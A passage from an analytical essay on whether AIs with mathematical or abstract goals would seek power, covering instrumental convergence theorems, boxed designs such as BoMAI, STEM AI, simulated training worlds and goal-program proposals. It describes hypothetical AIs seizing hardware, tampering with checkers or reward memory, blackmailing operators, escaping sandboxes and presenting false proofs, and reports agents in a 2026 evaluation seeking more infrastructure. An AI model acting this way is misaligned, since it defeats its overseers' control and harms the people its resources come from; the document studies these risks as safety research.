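The score reading is less straightforward. The running example assumed that the agent was certain to succeed in altering the checker, so more hardware could not improve its chances. But if people might notice and repair the checker, the agent has a reason to stop them. Some scores also have no natural maximum. If the chess robot wants the number in its register to be as big as possible, it will want a bigger register too.

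Under either of the other two readings of the goal, the agent cares about no region, so Theorem 2 does not apply to it, though Theorem 1 may. All plans are equally good to such an agent, including any that strip the Earth of resources. The goal by itself gives the agent no reason to choose or avoid these plans.

The condition also explains why *hard* goals are the worrying ones. Suppose an agent with the achievement reading can triple its hardware by breaking into other computers, but people might catch it and shut it down before it finds a proof. If the extra hardware would raise its chance of success from 63% to 95%, as in the running example, the attempt is worthwhile if the risk of being shut down is below about 33%. For an easier conjecture, where the existing hardware already gives a 98% chance, the agent has little to gain, so the risk must be below 2%. For a very hard one, where the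 agent starts with a 1% chance, it would accept a risk of up to about 66%, because it would probably fail anyway and so loses little by being shut down.

### One proof or endless digits

Computing the digits of pi and proving a conjecture are both mathematical tasks, but only the second can be finished. If twice the computing power yields twice as many digits, an agent that values each digit equally will always have a use for more hardware. The pi-calculating AI that Bostrom describes is dangerous for this reason. He warns that it might cooperate with people for a long time, but would change its behaviour as soon as it expected that destroying them would yield more digits.

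An agent that wants a single proof gains less and less from additional hardware. Under the running example's formula, going from c = 1 to c = 3 adds 32 percentage points, while going from c = 10 to c = 11 adds about 0.003 percentage points. Once the agent has a proof, one might expect it to stop.

Bostrom argues that even an agent with a limited goal might keep acquiring resources. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, use extra resources to verify that there are 32 and that they all meet the specifications. It could then run more batches of tests. Each batch would be worth much less than the one before, but if the agent had nothing better to do and lost nothing by testing, it would continue and keep acquiring resources to do so. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of a section of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the same argument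 for ten paperclips. It lists that case under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI diverts most resources into infrastructure for its goal at humanity's expense.

A proof is easier to check than a box of paperclips, but the checker might have a bug or the hardware might make an error. Suppose a proof has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, and each independent check has a 90% chance of finding and correcting any mistake that remains. The chance of a mistake falls to 0.1% after one check, 0.01% after two and 0.001% after three. It never reaches zero, so an agent that cares only about the proof being correct always has a reason to check again.

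This argument is valid but fragile, because it assumes that checking carries no penalty. Suppose a correct proof is worth 1 unit of utility and the designers subtract 0.00001 for each check. The third check adds 0.00009, but the fourth would add only 0.000009, so the agent stops after three. A small penalty of this kind would not reliably stop the pi calculator, because each new digit is worth as much as the last. A goal that an agent can complete is therefore safer than an endless one, although a penalty small enough to let the agent work on a hard conjecture might also let it take a great deal of hardware before it stops.

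*Superintelligence 12* mentions other possible limits, including short time horizons, aversion to risk and goals that take few resources to fulfil. One participant in the discussion suggested letting the agent settle for 89 to 95% certainty. Benson-Tilsen and Soares trace this idea back to Herbert Simon, who proposed in 1956 that agents should "satisfice", accepting any plan whose expected utility passes a threshold. They doubt that this would make an AI safe, because building a powerful second agent to do the job would also pass the threshold. In the running example, a threshold of 60% lets the agent search on its existing hardware, so it no longer has a reason to steal a million computers. But a search on stolen computers would also pass, and the threshold gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

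### How general is the result?

It is harder to establish that *most* goals lead to a search for power or resources than that one particular goal does. Turner proves that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have a best policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. He uses a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards, and he extends the results to many decision procedures that fall short of perfect optimisation. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that theorems of this kind don't show what they are meant to show, and in particular that they don't give strong support to fears of an AI catastrophe.

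Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports Thorstad's criticism and finds some truth on both sides. He notes that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model makes substantial assumptions about the environment, such as separate regions and particular rules for producing resources. In his own, more abstract approach, an agent's power is the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He then considers an agent with randomly generated final goals choosing between two positions. If the first offers every lottery the second does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position's set of lotteries extends beyond the second's in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. General-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might extend an agent's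 options in this way, though Tarsney concedes that this involves a good deal of idealisation.

In most real choices, each position offers something the other lacks. Tarsney's proof includes an example with ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In the second, it can make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, so that outcome has a probability of 3/12 and the others have 1/12 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one should choose the first position, where it is sure to be satisfied, because its chance in the second is only 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome should choose the second, where its chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Without knowing something about the agent's goals, nobody can say which position it would be likely to choose.

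Tarsney therefore thinks the general result may be of limited use in predicting what AIs will do. It becomes more useful if an AI has a good chance of getting near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Most agents would find that attractive unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to try. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, the result might be relatively uninformative.

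The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, is more sceptical. He finds that agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their desires. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doesn't think power is one of them. He also warns that some definitions of power make the claim that it is convergent true but uninteresting, since the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up is obviously useful. One critic of Gallow's draft replied that none of its models includes an action comparable to gathering resources, so they can't show that agents wouldn't gather them.

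This debate matters less for an AI with a known mathematical goal. If the AI wants to find a proof and computers help it search, it has a reason to want more computers, whatever a randomly chosen agent would want. Among Tarsney's examples, this AI most resembles the agent that likes only one outcome, because few possible futures contain a proof of a very hard conjecture. Minsky's argument could be right about this AI even if most possible agents had no interest in power.

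The general results can't rule out abstract goals either. Tarsney gives a probability of zero to utility functions that rate all outcomes equally, because a system with such a function has, in effect, no goals. An agent with the fact reading or the program reading rates all *physical* outcomes equally, so theorems about physical outcomes don't cover it. Tarsney also says he has given no argument that the goals of real AIs will be anything close to random. Abstract goals are very unusual among all possible goals, but that wouldn't matter if a designer wanted to give an AI one and knew how to instil it.

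*Superintelligence 12* quotes a different objection from the psychologist Steven Pinker. He accuses people who fear an AI takeover of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and points out that being smart isn't the same as wanting something. The second point is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments accept. Minsky's AI takes the computers because they would help it get the proof it wants, not because it wants to dominate anyone.

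### Limited agents and their hardware

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge two limitations of their model. The first is that their agent always finds the best plan, which would require it to be nearly omniscient. Real systems have to use approximations and rules of thumb. The model shows what a real system would do if it could work out how, but not when it would start. AI agents in a 2026 OpenAI evaluation tried to get better internet infrastructure for themselves, so a system doesn't have to be an ideal planner to find a strategy like acquiring resources.

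This limitation matters for Minsky's example because an omniscient agent would already know the proof and have no use for a supercomputer. The model fits an agent that needs energy to rearrange matter better than one that needs computing power to think. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that a model of limited agents might reveal additional instrumental goals, such as acquiring computing power and learning logical truths that are hard to compute. A more realistic model could therefore strengthen the case that an agent with mathematical goals would seek resources.

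The second limitation is that the agent is outside its universe. It has no body or computer that could break, so the model can represent self-preservation and increases in intelligence only crudely. For example, the modeller can add a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions if a certain region enters a certain state.

Neyer (2022), in *Questions about “formalizing instrumental goals”*, thinks this omission could reverse the conclusion. A real AI would depend on power stations, chip factories and international trade, none of which it could fully see or understand. If it stripped a region it considered unimportant, it might destroy something it needed to survive. Neyer, who worked on the reliability of Google's data centres, says it is very hard to get a robot even to reconnect optical cables reliably, whereas humans are cheap, versatile and able to repair themselves. Looking after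 humans might therefore be the AI's safest strategy.

In the discussion below the essay, Richard Ngo replied that this was a good argument against *suddenly* killing humans, but not against gradually automating away all their work. Donald Hobson added that a capable AI would treat its dependence on human-made chips as a weakness and soon fix it. Neyer welcomed Ngo's distinction and suggested discussing what an AI would do to keep people alive until it could replace them.

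Neyer's objection gives an AI a reason to be patient, but it doesn't show that the AI would be indifferent to physical resources. An AI that protects power stations because its proof search needs electricity has a strong instrumental interest in the physical world. How it pursues that interest depends on how much it still needs people, which could change as robots improve.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two ways for designers to avoid the problem. Designers could give the AI a goal that creates the right incentives for the places where people live, or they could choose not to build powerful autonomous maximisers. The second option includes building tools whose autonomy and range of actions are so limited that nobody would need to worry about their instrumental goals.

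## The case for confinement by design

Other researchers accept that an AI may have a physical goal, such as getting a high score, and try to confine it by design instead of relying on the goal's subject matter. One way is to set things up so that the AI would gain nothing by influencing the outside world. Another is to train it without the knowledge it would need to do so.

### Mapping an agent's incentives

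A causal influence diagram is a chart of what affects what in a decision problem. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which one node stands for the agent's decision, at least one stands for the utility the agent tries to maximise, and the rest stand for everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides.

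Their example is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and gets utility from the user's clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. The diagram therefore contains the path

posts → opinions → clicks

The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user, but it might also change the user's opinions to get more clicks, which they don't want. For example, emotional users may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong emotions could lead to more clicks.

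Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through X, to the utility. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility, so the agent has nothing to gain by steering X. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, some choice of numbers gives the agent the incentive. Other choices may not. For example, an agent that is already certain to find a proof has no use for more hardware, even if hardware lies on the path.

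The formal name for this is an *instrumental control incentive*. An agent has one on X if, for some alternative decision d and under every optimal policy,

E(U with X as it would be under d) ≠ E(U)

where everything except X, and whatever X goes on to affect, follows from the agent's actual decision. In the running example, an agent with the achievement reading would succeed 63% of the time instead of 95% if its hardware were what it would have been without the tripling, so it has an incentive to control its hardware. An agent with the score reading has the same kind of incentive to control the checker. Under the fact reading no arrow reaches the utility at all.

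The program reading fits the diagram less well, because the arrows stand for physical causes. A diagram for that reading would need arrows for logical dependence instead, but hardware would still not be on any path to the utility.

The rule also suggests how to repair a bad design. Everitt and colleagues would reward the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts the *original* user would make. This removes the path to reward through the user's opinions, but the system is still rewarded for choosing posts that the user would like. A designer could likewise reward the proof-seeking agent for its search plan's chance of success on the original hardware, as judged by a separate estimator. Tripling the hardware would then leave its reward at 63%, while a better plan would raise it. The agent would behave much as it would under the program reading, without having to care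 about anything abstract.

This works only if the agent can't influence the estimator. If it can, a new path runs from its decision through the estimator to its reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that this structure underlies the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI would manipulate its own objective function or its human overseer.

They also acknowledge that the diagrams show whether an incentive is possible but not how strong it is, that designers must already know what affects what, and that causal relationships that change over time are hard to draw. An instrumental control incentive also leaves out side effects, since every optimal policy might change X even though X has no influence on the utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects the same kind of path to intention by holding that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome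 helps it achieve utility. An AI whose diagram has no path through the outside world therefore has no reason to aim at changing that world, but it may still change it as a side effect.

Removing the path from an AI to the physical world is hard even when the AI only answers questions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) considers a question-answering system that might influence the world with its answer instead of passively predicting events. People read the answer and act on it, so the answer alone can be enough to affect the physical world.

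### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design that cuts this connection for as long as it matters. The paper presents its agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), as an exception to instrumental convergence. BoMAI is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns how its actions affect its reward and maximises that reward, so its goal falls under the score reading. An ordinary AIXI would probably learn that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If it could then find a way to take over the world and control that key, it would do so.

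BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the current episode ends *before* the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. Each episode has a time limit, and the next one begins only when an operator starts it.

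BoMAI is also myopic, and chooses actions to maximise only the reward for the current episode. It might persuade the operator to do almost anything after leaving the room, but by then the operator has given all the rewards for that episode, so nothing that happens outside can raise them. In the diagram, arrows run from BoMAI's actions to the outside world and from there to later episodes, but not back to any reward BoMAI is trying to obtain.

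Bostrom's argument about an agent that has goals only about one small volume of space does not apply to BoMAI, even though BoMAI has goals only about numbers that a person enters in one room. Help from outside would always arrive after BoMAI's deadline.

The longer version of the work by Cohen and his co-authors, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), gives a design for the room. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded, in order, by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and a second concrete box inside a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals. The computer is built into the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but can't take the machine apart. Cohen and his co-authors think a nation or a large company could easily afford the room.

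### The agent must believe the diagram

Even a perfect room would not be enough, because BoMAI acts on a world-model that it has to learn, and that model may contain paths that the real world lacks. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that "nice" properties of a causal influence diagram don't guarantee that an agent in the situation it describes will behave nicely.

In their example, the computer stores each reward the operator gives in its memory, and someone could later alter the stored number. BoMAI might come to believe that its true reward is whatever number the memory eventually holds. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting an outside process that leads to tampering with the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with it, the number given and the number stored have always been equal, so BoMAI can't learn from experience which of the two is its reward.

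When the evidence can't decide between two models, the agent's prior does. A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to different models before it has any experience. Cohen and colleagues designed BoMAI's prior to penalise models that need a lot of memory during an episode. They represent each model as a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. It has one working tape with a limited number of cells, ℓ, and another with no limit. During an episode the machine can use only the limited tape. Between episodes it can use the unlimited one, but it can't output any rewards. The prior probability of a model is proportional to

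β^Space / (S² · N)

where S is the number of internal states the machine has, N is the number of machines with that many states, Space is ℓ + log₂ S, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Each extra cell multiplies the model's probability by β. With β = 0.5, a model that needs 20 more cells than another, but is otherwise the same, starts out about a million times less probable.

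A model in which later tampering determines the reward has to output that reward during the episode, so it must predict what the operator will do after leaving, using only the limited tape. A model in which the reward is the number the operator enters can wait until the episode is over and then compute events outside on the unlimited tape. The penalty favours this second kind of model, in which BoMAI has nothing to gain from events outside.

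### The theorem and its assumptions

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if the rewards it describes do not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode have caused. Their main safety theorem is that, as β approaches 0,

P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI always uses a benign world-model) → 1

The result depends on three assumptions:

- The true description of BoMAI's environment is among the models it considers.
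- Every model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more space than a perfectly accurate model of the environment.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

The proof combines these assumptions with two facts about learning. As BoMAI gains experience, its model becomes arbitrarily accurate about the results of BoMAI's own behaviour. If β is small enough, BoMAI also very probably stops using models that need more space than the true one. By the second assumption, every accurate model that isn't benign needs more space than the true one, so only benign models are left.

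The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which rests on the intuition that modelling both the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. For each task, they found the smallest neural network among those with above-average results, and used the width of its largest layer as a rough measure of memory. A task with three variables needed a width of 8, while two tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. The trend is uneven, since the simplest task, with two variables, needed a width of 20. They do not claim to have settled the matter, and suggest a more direct test that would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

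The assumption is also stronger than the intuition behind it suggests. Under the paper's definition, a model that doesn't correspond to anything recognisable in the real world is not benign either. Suppose a model describes the room correctly but wrongly predicts that some odd request to the operator would lead to a huge reward. If BoMAI never makes the request, it may never discover the mistake. The assumption has to rule out such models too, although the false prediction might take very little memory to store. Evidence that large worlds need large models would not support this part of the assumption.

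### What BoMAI would still do

The theorem gives no guarantee about BoMAI's behaviour before it settles on benign models. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would learn very early that opening the door ends its rewards. A human mentor chooses its actions in some episodes and could teach it this directly. To form an elaborate plan in the outside world, BoMAI would need to know far more about that world, which it never observes.

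Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns rewards at least as well as the mentor, while asking for the mentor's help less and less. The proof applies to an algorithm that nobody could run, because BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it. They compare BoMAI to minimax, a theoretical method for choosing moves in a game, which was developed long before practical programs could play at a superhuman level.

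Inside the room, BoMAI still aims for high rewards, so it has a reason to offer solutions that *look* right to the operator, whether or not they are. Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe kind of failure because people can notice it and try again. If one solution turned out to be faulty, for instance, the operators could ask BoMAI for the best argument against the next one. Mathematical proofs would suit the scheme well because an automatic checker could replace the operator's judgement. But BoMAI would exploit a bug in the checker, and people outside would then receive a false proof.

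They worry more about blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. They add that a threat to destroy the world would probably not be the most credible threat BoMAI could make. Their defence works only if the operator recognises which later actions would serve BoMAI's purpose, and they accept that BoMAI might use the operator without the operator knowing.

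### Training on science alone

The other approach tries to limit what the AI learns. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings with transparency tools to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Deceiving people would be much harder for a model that had never learned about them.

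This resembles the original hope about mathematical goals, but Hubinger doesn't think the subject matter makes the goal safe. He expects that, in the limit, the best STEM AIs would have instrumental goals that put them in conflict with humans, so STEM AI probably fails at outer alignment. The scheme could still be safe overall if keeping the AI ignorant of humans and inspecting its thinking stopped such reasoning from arising in practice.

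Inner alignment, the problem of getting a model to actually pursue the training objective, also remains unsolved. A model limited to permitted subjects might still build another model that isn't. Hubinger suggests that developers could use their tools to prevent the model from doing any internal search for ways to achieve a goal, or allow such a search only if it is myopic. The second option reuses part of BoMAI's design. Hubinger hopes that leaving humans out of the training data would make either option easier to enforce, because a model that has to represent agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

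He divides competitiveness into two questions. The first is whether a leading team could train such a system without losing its lead. In 2020 he thought this would depend on how hard scientific problems were for machine learning compared with other domains, such as language. The second is whether the finished system would do what people want from advanced AI. He thought confinement to science could be a severe restriction, although new medicines or nanotechnology might be more valuable than anything another kind of AI could offer.

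Mennen hoped that AIs with abstract goals could help delay dangerous AI. Hubinger fears that STEM AI might hasten it instead, by providing powerful technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without helping to make it safe. STEM AI is the only one of the eleven proposals he reviews that can't assist with alignment research, since aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people. He says it might still help indirectly, by working on technologies such as whole-brain emulation or by giving its owners a large enough advantage to invest heavily in making other AIs safe.

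### Training in another world

A model that knew only mathematics couldn't do much else. Simulated training worlds are meant to give a model a much broader education while still withholding knowledge of our world. Jacob Cannell's essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* proposes "simboxes", simulated worlds in which designers could test whether an AI is intelligent and altruistic before releasing it. The AIs would grow up in low-tech settings, often with magic in place of technology, and would generally be born and die there. They would lack the concepts of computation and simulation. People could watch them, but almost no information from outside would reach them.

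Cannell argues that what an agent can do depends mostly on what it has had the chance to learn. If John von Neumann had grown up in a village in 400 BCE, he might have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, but would more likely have been a farmer. Cannell does not propose to confine an AI that has read much of the internet and knows it is in a simulation, because it could be hard to contain and its awareness would spoil the test. He worries less that AIs will hack their way out than that they might behave well only because they expect a god to judge them after death. Designers would therefore need to create belief systems without such a judgement.

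A proposal posted online in 2026 would apply a similar idea to language models. Developers would use existing models to write about an invented world nothing like ours, then train a new model on that material alone. If the new model had to do real work, they would give it only the facts the task required. A second model would monitor the new model's reasoning and stop the run if the new model began to suspect that its world was artificial.

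Cannell would keep the concept of a simulation out of the AI's mind, whereas the 2026 proposal would leave it in place so that the monitor could detect the AI using it. An AI without the concept might still reason its way towards the conclusion that its world is simulated, but in a roundabout form that the monitor wouldn't recognise. That seems a good objection to relying on ignorance alone, but the 2026 proposal depends heavily on the monitor. The proposal concedes that, without one, a superintelligence would certainly realise that its world was invented.

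Its author compares two ways of withholding knowledge. If developers removed only the theory of relativity from an otherwise accurate education, the AI would notice that its physics was inconsistent and could reconstruct the missing theory. Gaps in a wholly invented world would not reveal anything about the real one. However, existing models learned from people, so the text they produce might contain traces of human writing, and a capable AI might infer a good deal from those traces. The author considers this one of the scheme's most likely points of failure. Another is theft, since a thief could tell the model about the real world and run it without the monitor.

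A commenter argued that training one AI on an invented world is feasible, and that the practical difficulty is ensuring nobody trains AIs on the real one, which would mean giving up almost every current use of AI. The suggested answer was to have a weaker AI that knows our world pass selected concepts to a stronger one that doesn't. But engineering, medicine and traffic planning all require many facts about our world, so the stronger AI would learn more about it as its work became more useful.

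### What the mathematical AIs of 2026 learned from

Hubinger left open how well machine learning would do at hard scientific problems. By 2026 it was doing very well at mathematics, and the best-documented achievements came from general models. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's AI, Claude, wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

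*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem ran an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as a large language model, a type of system that learns mainly from human text, and lists coding and general office work among its strengths. Fable 5.1 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5.1, also had the strongest cybersecurity skills of any model the company had released. So a model about as capable as the one that proved the theorem was also unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. STEM AI was supposed to separate mathematical ability from that kind of knowledge.

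Martin also reports a later experiment, in which 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 produced the proof again in 28.7 hours without direction from a researcher. They received 60 statements to prove, 47 lemmas from the earlier project and a one-sentence sketch of the classical route. Before its release, the same model designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

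Some of the model's general knowledge was useful for the proof itself. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes for one another and record finished work. The team chose that type of database partly because Claude already knew how to use it. Coordination mattered because early attempts at the September proof had failed when agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. A model that had never encountered other agents might have worked poorly in a team of 1,000, even if it knew enough number theory.

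The other large proof of the autumn is weaker evidence about training. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result runs to 43.1 million lines of Lean. This doesn't show what the agents had learned beforehand. However, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 715 papers and books behind the project, and they gave the agents a blueprint to follow. Mathematical literature is human writing, with authors, dates, acknowledgements and occasional mistakes, so even a model trained only on mathematics would learn something about people unless its developers removed everything but the formal statements.

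A specialised prover trained from the start only on formal proofs would be a fairer test of STEM AI. Developers can reach the frontier of mathematics with general models, and the same training run gives them a system that can also program and do physics. This doesn't show that a specialised prover would fail, but it makes restricting a system's knowledge look commercially unattractive, because a company that did so would give up abilities that its competitors' models have.

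Anthropic restricted what the agents could do. Each of the 1,000 agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. One program checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another system reviewed the team's actions afterwards. In the diagrams, a sandbox removes the arrow from the agents' decisions to outside computers, but only while the agents can't get out. If an agent that wanted more hardware found a way out, both the path and the incentive would return.

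BoMAI's design is more robust in one respect, because it doesn't need the AI to be ignorant. Cohen and colleagues intend their argument to hold even for an omniscient agent that could see how to seize control of its reward, so a general model could in principle work under the same rules. But BoMAI's designers write its prior as a formula and can make β as small as they like. A trained neural network has no such setting, so developers would need another way to make it treat the end of an episode as the end of everything it cares about.

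## The case for abstract goals that are meant to act on the world

Some researchers want to give an AI a mathematically defined goal and expect it to change the physical world to serve that goal. They are drawn to mathematics because people can specify a program exactly, while nobody knows how to do that for "a good future".

A goal can have an exact mathematical definition and still be about physical objects, like a utility function that counts paperclips. Consider a short program that counts the prime numbers below one million and outputs 78,498. An AI could want that output to be even, want some computer to run the program, or want a park to contain as many trees as the program outputs. The first goal gives the AI nothing to do, because the output is a mathematical fact it can't change. The other two are physical goals, because they give the AI a use for a computer in one case and for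 land and 78,498 saplings in the other.

### The insulated goal-program

The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake proposes giving a very intelligent AI the single final goal of running a particular program unaltered. Designers would put everything they value inside this *goal-program*. It might contain a simulated utopia, or uploaded human minds who judge how well simulated worlds fit human values. It might also contain simulated researchers with as much time as they need to work out what a good future would be.

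The proposal splits the alignment problem into building an AI whose goal is to run the program and writing a program that is good to run. This split makes the program easier to write. A designer who tells a powerful AI to make people happy has to worry that it will satisfy the wording in some terrible way. Leake's AI can't influence what happens inside the program, so the program doesn't have to withstand a superintelligence looking for loopholes. The simplest way to insulate the program from the AI is to make the program deterministic and give it no input, so that its code alone determines what happens in it. Leake would prefer to give the program a description of the world as it was before the AI changed it.

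Under Mennen's proposal, a careful team might build a safe AI and a careless company might still destroy the world six months later. Leake also wants to solve this problem. Leake's AI would do whatever it took to run its program, so it would have a reason to stop the careless company.

Leake expects the AI to destroy everything in the physical world and turn the universe into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, because running a program takes hardware. Leake accepts this in the hope that people, or at least their values, would survive inside the program. Anyone who cares about actual forests, or about the people now alive rather than simulations of them, has a strong reason to reject this plan. The AI would also stop anyone from correcting a mistake in the program, since that would mean altering it.

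A commenter who once favoured a similar scheme raised more practical objections. Nobody has a suitable goal-program, and the most obvious ingredient, an uploaded human, probably won't exist before advanced AI. If developers did have a good imitation of human judgement, they could use it to guide an AI directly and leave the world intact. The commenter added that nobody knows how to build an AI motivated to run a given program. Vanessa Kosoy replied that a theory defining what it means for the universe to run a program solves this last problem "to a 0th approximation".

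### What counts as running a program?

A goal of running a program makes sense only if some physical processes run that program and others don't. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every *finite-state automaton*, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and tries to answer it.

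Putnam argues that an ordinary rock runs an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Radiation from outside keeps changing the rock slightly, so its exact physical state never repeats. Let s₁ to s₇ be its states during the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, and define a as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. If Putnam is right, Leake's AI has nothing to do, because every rock already runs the goal-program.

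Chalmers objects that a real implementation must be reliable. Whenever the rock is in state a, it must go on to state b, but under slightly different conditions it might have gone to another state. An implementation must also cover the rules that the automaton didn't use. If one rule leads from C to D, the physical system must be one that would have moved to D if it had been in C. Putnam's construction matches only a trace, the sequence of states in one run.

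These requirements are easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably passes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Let [i, j] mean that the clock is in state i and the dial is in state j. Someone can match [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on to the states the automaton passes through on one run. If that run misses a state, they can match [1, 2], [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on to a run that starts from the missed state. Once they have repeated this until every state is matched, the object satisfies all the rules, including the unused ones. Chalmers concludes that any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

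This is awkward for Leake, because a deterministic program with no input and limited memory is such an automaton if described only by its overall states. Chalmers responds by defining implementation in terms of a class of automata that places much tighter constraints on the physical system.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends the weaker claim that any open physical system implements an automaton's trace over a limited period. Bishop is writing about whether computers could have minds, but the claim also matters for a goal-program that only has to run once. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, considers a different problem, that one physical system can implement several automata at once.

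A more practical test is how much of the computation someone must do to interpret the machine's states. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that the whole numbers could "implement" any computation in Putnam's sense if someone paired step N with the number N. But that pairing is just a list of the steps, so writing it requires doing the computation first. Designers could therefore require that translating a machine's states into those of the goal-program be much easier than running the program from scratch. This would exclude the rock, although one machine could still pass the test for two different programs.

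### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy was referring to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. In this theory, roughly, the universe runs a program if the universe's physical state depends on the program's output.

The agent in this theory is uncertain about mathematics as well as physics. Γ is the set of possible "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program under consideration, and Φ is the set of possible physical states. A hypothesis is a joint belief about the two. An operation called the *bridge transform* adds a third element, α, the set of computational universes that the physical facts do not distinguish. If every member of α assigns a program the same output, the physical facts determine that output, and the program counts as running.

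In the simplest case, one program outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1, and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The distance between the two distributions is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability the agent can give to the program *not* running is 1 minus this distance, or 0.3. This limit would be 1 if the lamp behaved the same way whatever the output, and 0 if it lit up exactly when the output was 1, in which case the program would certainly be running. The agent can never be certain that a program isn't running, because a closer look at the world might reveal more computations.

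This seems a good answer to Putnam. The rock's state would be the same no matter what the goal-program's output was, so it gives the agent no reason to think the program is running.

The test works only if the agent treats the output as an open question. If you ask whether the universe is running 2+2, Kosoy says, the answer is always yes. With ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform would imply that more or less every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use *Knightian uncertainty*, in which the agent considers a set of probability distributions without assigning a probability to each one.

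Whether a program counts as running might then seem to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel suggest that it may still be objective, because an agent that has learned a fact is itself a physical record of that fact. But this could create a loophole for a goal-program. If an AI proved what the program's final output would be, it might count the program as having run, even though nobody inside had experienced anything.

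A goal can close that loophole by covering the intermediate steps. One of Kosoy and Appel's examples is an agent that wants gliders in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Gliders are small patterns that travel across the grid. A stretch of the grid's history counts only if the physical world carries out the computations that lead up to it. Let h be such a stretch, g a complete history that continues it, and L(g) the agent's *loss*, which is lower for better histories. The agent's overall loss is

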